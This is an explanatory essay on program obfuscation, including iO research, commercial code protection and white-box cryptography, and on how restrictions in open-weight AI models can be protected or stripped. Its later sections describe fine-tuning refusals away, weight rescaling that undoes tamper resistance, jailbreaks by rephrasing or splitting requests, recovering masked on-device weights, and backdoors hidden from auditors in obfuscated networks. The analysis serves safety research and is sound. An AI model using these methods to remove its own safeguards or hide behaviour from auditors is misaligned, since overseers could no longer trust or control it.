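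Part of the scheme exists as working code. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter accompanying a podcast interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so replacing it with a table of the output for each input would hide its code perfectly.

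The test code also falls well short of the theory. According to Suegami's list of the gaps in mid-2025, FHE computations on encodings supported only linear operations, and the hash step was missing. The obfuscated file contained an encrypted key instead of a whole encrypted program. The team had also found that its pseudorandom function couldn't be proved secure, and the parameters might have been too optimistic. Only the method of entering the input matched the design exactly. A complete and secure version would therefore need more than six hours and 50 gigabytes, even for four bits.

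Apon, Huang and colleagues reported better figures a decade earlier, in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014). They obfuscated a check for a 16-bit password on a 32-core machine. This took about seven hours and produced 31 gigabytes, and checking one guess took another three hours. But they aimed for only 52 bits of security, and an attack of 2^52 steps takes 52 days at a billion steps a second. They also used one of the early multilinear maps on which researchers later found attacks. Constructions were better understood by the time of the later experiment, but they still required a lot of computation.

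### The Machina iO targets for 2026

Machina iO, as the project is now called, belongs to the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group. It met its first two goals for 2025 on time, a new scheme in February and a toy implementation in March. It had also hoped to run FHE on encodings by October 2025, but PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap lists FHE multiplication as a target for the first quarter of 2026. An annotated version of the roadmap on PSE's preview site gives more detail about progress:

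| Target | Planned for | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FHE multiplication on encodings | Q1 2026 | Circuit written; tests on encodings under way |
| Faster lookup tables | Q2 2026 | Written; paper in preparation |
| Keeping errors small as the input grows, with a stand-in pseudorandom function | Q2 2026 | Design settled; no code yet |
| A real pseudorandom function for that step | Q2–Q3 2026 | Planned from existing parts |
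| Obfuscation with 64-bit inputs | Q3 2026 | Not yet reached |
| Checking short proofs | Q4 2026 to Q1 2027 | Not yet started |

Reaching the 64-bit target would be a real advance, because a table for 64-bit inputs would need about 1.8 × 10^19 entries. But under the annotated roadmap, a detailed estimate of the hardware and running time could replace a working demonstration. In late July 2026, Buterin still called Diamond iO infeasible, though perhaps only a few optimisations away from a few uses. As of August, the newest obfuscation posts on PSE's blog were a series from May about FHE keys tied to particular circuits.

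Even 64 bits is far short of the 80,000 needed for a 10-kilobyte proof. The saving from FHE remains mostly theoretical until the obfuscated part can check such a proof.

### Local mixing

Other researchers no longer try to reduce security to a well-defined mathematical problem. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes local mixing, which adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles it, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. Its designers hope to learn from attacking and repairing it, as designers of hash functions did.

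Mixing works best on reversible circuits. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four inputs, so long chains of ordinary gates destroy information. A reversible gate loses no information, and designers can replace it with arbitrarily long sequences of other reversible gates. The gate they use has three wires and flips the bit on the third unless the first is 0 and the second is 1.

Two such gates can compute the toy program's check, which refuses 6 and 7, the inputs whose top bits a and b are both 1. Both gates act on a refusal wire that starts at 0. The first gate reads a and then b, and the second reads a helper wire fixed at 0 and then b. On 6 and 7, only the first gate flips the refusal wire. On every other input, both gates flip it or neither does, so it ends at 0.

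The helper wire creates a new weakness. An attacker who sets it to 1 makes the second gate flip every time. If no other gate uses that wire, the program then refuses 2 and 3 but answers 6 and 7. The designers add a hardening step before mixing so that an attacker learns nothing from setting wrong helper values or running the circuit backwards.

Buterin calls local mixing "a wild and risky bet" that sits on "a graveyard of failed attempts at white-box cryptography". Hash functions took three decades to mature, and the designers of local mixing hope that AI will shorten that process to a few years. Until people have spent years attacking it, local mixing offers developers no more assurance than the methods already on the market.

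### What vendors ship

Commercially protected programs have to run at nearly normal speed, which limits how much the protection can hide. One common method obscures the control flow, the order in which parts of the program run. The vendor cuts the code into blocks and puts them in a single loop, where a variable determines which block runs next. The vendor also adds fake branches with conditions that always give the same result. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, so a branch for the odd case never runs. A person reading the code may not notice this, but a tool that simplifies formulas will often detect it.

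To virtualise code, the vendor invents a private instruction set, translates the sensitive part of the program into it, and ships the result with an interpreter. An ordinary decompiler then shows the interpreter but not the program it runs. *Endogenous Interpretation* points out that stacking several interpreters needn't make the underlying computation deeper, because together they still form one machine that moves from state to state. Translation can permanently remove variable names and the programmer's reasons for a design, but it must preserve the structure that produces the outputs, or the program would stop working.

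An analyst who records the program while it runs captures only the code executed in that run. If a check refuses an input, the recording may contain none of the blocked feature's code. This protects the feature only until someone gets past the check and can record that code too.

Vendors often add self-checking code, in which several checksums cover the program and one another. An attacker who changes one part must then defeat the other checks too. But these checks detect only changes to the program, so someone who works out F from an unchanged copy and rewrites it elsewhere never triggers them.

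White-box cryptography builds a cipher's key into large lookup tables so that the key never appears in memory. Stanley Chow and colleagues published such a design for the standard cipher AES in 2002. Two years later, Olivier Billet and colleagues showed how to extract the key in about 2^30 steps, which takes roughly a second at a billion steps per second. Even if the key stayed perfectly hidden, a customer could copy the tables and use them to decrypt just as well as with the key.

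### How well these methods last

Buterin compares ordinary software obfuscation to the Caesar cipher and says it is regularly broken. In the public WhibOx contest of 2017, designers submitted 94 white-box programs for AES, and attackers extracted the key from every one. They broke most within a day, and the strongest lasted 28 days. The attackers had no documentation, but they knew which cipher each program computed, and an analyst of unfamiliar commercial software may not know that much.

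AI models can take over some of the analysis. In 2024, Constantinos Patsakis and colleagues gave four language models scrambled scripts from the Emotet malware campaign. The best model, GPT-4, recovered about 70% of the web addresses hidden in them. Such scripts are much easier to read than virtualised code, but GPT-4 was also far weaker than current models. The experiment measured accuracy rather than working hours, so a vendor can't use it to estimate how much sooner a protected program will be broken.

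The vendor is at a disadvantage in this contest. *Endogenous Interpretation* distinguishes the computation needed to run a scrambled program from the effort needed to recognise what it does. Vendors can increase that effort only by methods that customers will tolerate, and customers don't want a game that runs at half speed. Better AI reduces the effort for every program already sold.

### When a delay is enough

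Some vendors need protection only for a limited time. A new game earns much of its revenue soon after release, so protection that fails after a few months may still have paid for itself. William Volckmann estimated in 2024, from 86 games protected by the commercial system Denuvo, that a very early crack reduces a game's total revenue by about 20% on average, while a crack after 12 weeks causes almost no loss. The obfuscated security patch that Garg and colleagues suggested would also need to last only until most customers had updated.

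The delay lasts only until the first attacker succeeds, because everyone else can then download the result. Suppose 100 people try to break a program, each with an independent 1% chance of success in a given week. The chance that at least one succeeds that week is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Even if a vendor's own testers fail for a month, the public may therefore break the program sooner.

A vendor can reduce the damage by scrambling each copy differently, so an attack on one doesn't work unchanged on the next. This helps if every customer has to attack their own copy, as with a key that opens only one account. It does little to protect a blocked feature that is the same in every copy, because one customer can extract the feature and share it.

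Delaying the removal of a restriction is a poor defence when removing it later would do just as much harm. For example, a key that protects years of private email would be as useful to a thief next year as it is today.

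## Restrictions built into AI models

An AI model is also a program, and most released models contain restrictions. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons, and often add a separate filter that screens prompts and answers. Here F is the model without refusals and R is the model as released. Many developers publish open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers. Published weights are harder to protect than ordinary code because an attacker can use standard training software to change the function they compute.

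### Retraining the refusals away

A separate filter gives little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone with the weights can trivially switch it off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, makes this point but still recommends filters to prevent accidental misuse and stop unskilled attackers.

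A refusal trained into the weights has no single gate that an attacker could set to 0, but an attacker can remove it with more training. They collect some requests and the answers they want. For each weight, the training software calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would make those answers more likely. It then moves all the weights a small step in these directions, called the gradient, and repeats the process. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and even harmless ones can weaken it by accident.

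Removing the restriction recovers F, whereas retraining produces some other function, F′, which may include knowledge that F lacked because the attacker adds material of their own. The definitions of obfuscation limit what a program reveals about R, but not how useful R's abilities are to someone building F′. By the definition of iO, an obfuscated R is no better a starting point than the stripped program E. But a stripped language model could still be an excellent starting point, because it needs knowledge of language, mathematics and chemistry to give the permitted answers.

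### Removing the knowledge before release

The nearest thing to E among today's models is one that never saw the dangerous material, because the developer filtered it out of the training data. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences available. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted retraining far better than models that developers had patched afterwards. (A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt.)

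A month earlier, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow retraining. One of their examples is a model with only two weights, a and b. The input x is 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs abx. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. The error is ½(ab − 1)², and its slope at this point is −1 for a and 0 for b. One training step of size 1 therefore raises a to 1 and leaves b at 1, after which the model is always right.

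With a = 0 and b = 0, the model also outputs 0 every time, but both slopes are 0, so this kind of training never changes a or b. The other model recovers in a single step, even though the two are functionally equivalent and the same size.

Large models have the same property to a lesser degree. They contain pairs of weight matrices that affect the answers only through their product, so multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant changes the speed of training but not the answers. In the two-weight model, the product ab changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 1/10.

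Rosati and colleagues tested this on a pair of models with 6.9 billion weights each, from an earlier study of data filtering called *Deep Ignorance*. The developers of one had filtered out text on dangerous biology. Rosati and colleagues trained both on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for 293 updates, three times each, with and without rescaling:

| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
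|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled for speed | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to be slow | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

A rescaling that takes one pass over the weights and no extra data removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions. The opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Unlearning, which is meant to delete knowledge after training, had the same weakness in a much smaller model. In one run, recovering the deleted ability took 280 steps without rescaling and 25 steps with it.

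Three short runs on one pair of models are not enough to support Rosati and colleagues' suggestion that filtering may add little or no resistance once we allow for such rescaling. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although its score varied by about 5 points between runs. The results are better evidence that the usual way of measuring resistance, which is to retrain the weights exactly as the developer released them, can greatly overstate the work an attacker has to do.

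Conversely, a model can keep information that its answers no longer show. In another of their examples, a one-weight model learns a secret label, +1 or −1, and then trains on harmless examples whose correct answer is 0. If each step moves the weight halfway to the new target, the weight is about +0.0005 or −0.0005 after the secret step and ten harmless ones. The model now answers almost 0, but anyone who can read the weight can recover the label from its sign.

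### Obfuscating the model and its filter together

Obfuscation could in principle hide the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves that iO for circuits can also be used to obfuscate neural networks, including language models. The developer translates the network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and translates the result back into a network.

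A circuit for a model with 7 billion weights would need about 10^13 gates to produce one token, far more than today's obfuscators can handle. The model does about 7 billion multiplications per token, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 1,500 gates.

If someone managed to obfuscate a model together with its filter, the two would form one program with no visible boundary between them. The user's file would still contain numbers that training software could adjust, but they would belong to an obfuscated circuit instead of being the model's weights. If the result were a perfect black box, its gradients would be useless to an attacker, who could learn only what anyone can learn by asking the model questions.

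iO promises less. If some program with R's behaviour is useless for retraining, and the developer pads R to that program's size, then the obfuscated R is useless for retraining as well. As before, the argument needs an efficient way to check whether an attack worked, and a set of exam questions would do. After obfuscation, nobody could tell the two-weight model that recovers in one step from the one that never recovers, so no efficient attack could do noticeably better on one than on the other.

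Nobody has shown that a language model has an equivalent that is useless for retraining. The test from "When a blocked feature stays blocked" suggests that one would be hard to find for several reasons.

E must answer exactly as R does, so any prompt that R's filter should have caught but missed will also work on E. People find such prompts, called jailbreaks, by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. The attacker runs the program on their own computer, so they can try a million phrasings without anyone noticing or closing their account.

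The developer also needs an upper limit on E's size. In ordinary software, the developer can often replace the blocked code with idle gates, but in a language model most weights contribute to answers on many subjects. Tse and colleagues mention recent work that trains selected abilities into separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the release. That would produce something like a stripped program without obfuscation, but researchers have done it only at small scale.

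Finally, someone who has E's code and general knowledge must be unable to work out the blocked answers. This could be true of arbitrary facts, such as customers' phone numbers that the model memorised during training. It is much less likely for a branch of chemistry, because an attacker can work out much of it from the permitted chemistry and a few textbooks.

Obfuscation also doesn't stop anyone from training a copy on R's answers. The copy has ordinary weights, so the attacker can go on to retrain it on the blocked subject with material from elsewhere. Unlike a server, a program on the user's computer can't limit the number of queries. (Slow obfuscation would help by accident. At one answer a day, a processor would produce only 365 training examples a year.)

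### Masked weights on users' devices

Some designers already try to hide the weights of models that run on customers' devices, using methods that take less computation than obfuscation. A secure processor could protect the weights, but it is too small and slow to run a whole language model. It therefore sends masked weights to the ordinary graphics processor, which does the large multiplications, and then removes the effect of the mask from the results.

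The mask must take little computation to remove. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but correcting for it would take as much work as the original multiplication. Designers therefore use simpler masks. They change a small share of the weights, add a matrix with a simple structure, shuffle the columns, or multiply each column by a constant.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight masks in seven published schemes all consist of these four operations. They attacked five of the schemes, and also the most general combination of the four operations. The attacker in their tests knew the public model from which the company had started, saw the weights under several different masks, and had about 1% as much training data as the company. They tried ten combinations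 of model and task, using models with 86 million to 1.54 billion weights:

| What the attacker started from | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The company's real weights | 91.1% |
| Masked weights, five published schemes | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| Masked weights, all four operations combined | 90.0% |
| Only the public model | 62.5% |

The masks gave almost no protection against this attack. Zhou and colleagues propose a new scheme that also mixes columns and rows with each other. With it, the copy's accuracy averaged 62.2% across nine of the ten settings. But they tested it with the same attack, without adapting it to the new masks. In two of the nine settings, the copy was still 9 and 16 points more accurate than one made from the public model alone. A company shouldn't rely on the scheme until other people have tried to break it.

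The study is about stealing a model rather than removing its refusals, but an attacker who recovers the weights can retrain them. The last row of the table roughly shows what someone can achieve with a little training data and no access to the company's weights. The models were tested on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so the figures may not carry over to chatbots. Zhou and colleagues left out graphics processors that can protect a whole computation themselves, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell designs. A developer who uses those doesn't need masks but has to trust the manufacturer.

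### Models that need a token for every prompt

The *OML* proposal would let anyone download a model but make it work properly only with the owner's permission. For each prompt x, the user sends the owner a value computed from x, such as a hash, and the owner signs it. The program gives the model's answer if it receives this signature as a valid token, and a useless answer otherwise.

As shown earlier, *OML* fails to prove that iO would prevent removal of the token check, because both programs compared in its proof contain the whole model. The proof is hard to repair because the tokens are signed. As with signed licences, a valid token exists for every prompt, so every program equivalent to R must be able to give all the model's answers.

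Tokens from a PRF avoid this problem. The program accepts a token w for the prompt x only if G(w) = G(f(x)), as in the logging scheme from "Marks and reports that an attacker can strip from a program". For any one prompt without a token, we can use the generator argument to replace the program with one that refuses that prompt whatever the user enters. We repeat this for every other prompt without a token. The final program is equivalent to a short table of the authorised answers, with no model in it. Someone with 1,000 tokens would therefore learn 1,000 answers and nothing else about the model, including its weights.

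This argument takes up to 2^n swaps for n-bit prompts, so the obfuscator, the PRF and the generator all need subexponential security. In this simple form, the proof also assumes that the attacker chooses the authorised prompts before seeing the program.

The user can still train a copy on the authorised answers. *OML* applies a standard result from learning theory, by which an attacker needs about

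(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers to random prompts to get a copy whose average squared error is at most ε, except with probability δ. Here d measures how complicated the model may be. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. *OML* concludes that owners should issue fewer tokens than this. But that wouldn't guarantee safety, because the formula gives a number of answers that is enough, not one that is necessary. An attacker who starts from another good model may need far fewer.

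To use tokens for safety, the owner also has to see the user's prompt, because the owner can't tell from a hash whether a prompt is harmful. Users who send their prompts lose much of the privacy that makes a local model attractive.

OML 1.0, the version people can use today, can detect unreported use of a model but doesn't block any use. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, called fingerprints, and companies that offer the model to the public agree to report every use. Inspectors send fingerprint prompts to these services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission, it loses a deposit. A company that fails to report 5% of its queries would escape 100 checks with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

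In tests on a model with about 7 billion weights, the owner could add about 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of quality, and at least half of them typically survived ordinary retraining. *OML* also notes that customers can remove fingerprints by averaging the weights of several copies. No inspector checks a model that someone uses privately, so fingerprints help collect fees from businesses but can't enforce a refusal.

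### Decrypting only permitted answers

Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi sketched a different plan for Machina iO in a draft passage that remains only as a hidden comment in the source of their 2025 proposal. In this plan, people's data, the model trained on it and the model's answers all stay encrypted under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Anyone can run the model, but the decryption key is inside an obfuscated program that decrypts an answer only if the user supplies a proof that the data's owners permit this use. For instance, patients could allow researchers to use their medical records to design cancer drugs but not deadly viruses.

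An attacker could retrain a model even if its weights were encrypted, because FHE allows any computation, including training. But the attacker couldn't read the retrained model's answers without a valid proof, so the proof has to show both that the prompt was acceptable and that the answer came from the approved model.

The plan resembles the holiday email example, in which a program decrypts some messages and refuses others. The two-key argument that protected the private emails works only if no forbidden message has a valid proof, apart from the one fake that the argument itself uses. Suegami and Bottazzi intend to use very short proofs. In such proof systems, false proofs exist even though nobody can find them, so the two programs in the argument are no longer equivalent and iO alone isn't enough. Rules stored on a blockchain raise the same difficulty because they depend on signatures.

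Writing the rule is probably harder than the cryptography. A program can check whether an answer names a substance on a list, but it can't check what the user plans to do, and the same answer may help to make a medicine or a poison. Once the program has decrypted an answer, the user can do anything with it, including use it to train a copy of the model. The user would also have to run the whole model under FHE, which *OML* estimates often makes a computation 1,000 to 100,000 times as slow.

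Tse and colleagues give cryptographic and hardware methods one short entry, covering encrypted weights and keys managed on the graphics processor. These methods would let people run or change a model only after an authorised decryption. Tse and colleagues call them conceptually promising but say that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the most capable models. Sixteen months earlier, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) described weight encryption as promising but early-stage, so the assessment has hardly changed.

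For now, developers protect models mostly by controlling who gets access to them and when. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Inspecting a restriction that nobody can read

Open weights also have benefits that obfuscation would remove. Outside researchers can look for biases and faults, study how a model reaches its answers, and retrain it to find out what an attacker could get from it. Tse and colleagues recommend this retraining test before every open release, and it requires full access to the weights.

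iO hides a program's structure from auditors as well as from attackers. Suppose a developer says that a filter blocks only questions about weapons. With readable code, outsiders can check this. With an obfuscated program they can only ask questions, and they may never think to ask about the other subjects that the filter blocks. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that a dishonest developer could use the same tools to hide unwanted behaviour from auditors who have the complete file.

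A developer could answer some of these concerns by publishing a proof along with the obfuscated program. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (Bartusek, Jawale and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of provably correct obfuscation for another purpose, to let someone who holds a quantum state as evidence for a claim convince others without revealing the evidence. The prover publishes an encoded version of the state, an obfuscated program for checking it, and a proof that they prepared both honestly. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else.

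For a restricted model, the statement to be proved might be that obfuscating some program R with some random bits r gives exactly this file, and that R sends every prompt through the published filter before the model sees it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model. The proof wouldn't help an attacker, since by definition a simulator can produce one that looks just as good without knowing R. The method needs a random string that everyone can see, but no trusted party has to keep a secret.

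The full scheme of Bartusek and colleagues also assumes that if two programs each look, once obfuscated, like a program that always refuses, then a program that joins them does too. Programs like C and D from the 2001 impossibility proof violate this, so it can hold only for less contrived pairs. A developer who only wants to attach a proof to an obfuscated model doesn't need this assumption.

Such proofs suit statements that someone with R could check quickly, such as which filter it contains. The statement "This model never explains how to make a nerve agent" is different because it concerns every possible prompt. To prove it, the developer would need a precise definition of a forbidden explanation and a short argument that covers all prompts, and nobody knows how to give either for a language model.

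Naming the filter also helps attackers if they can read its code. They can then test prompts against the filter alone, which is much faster than running the obfuscated model each time.
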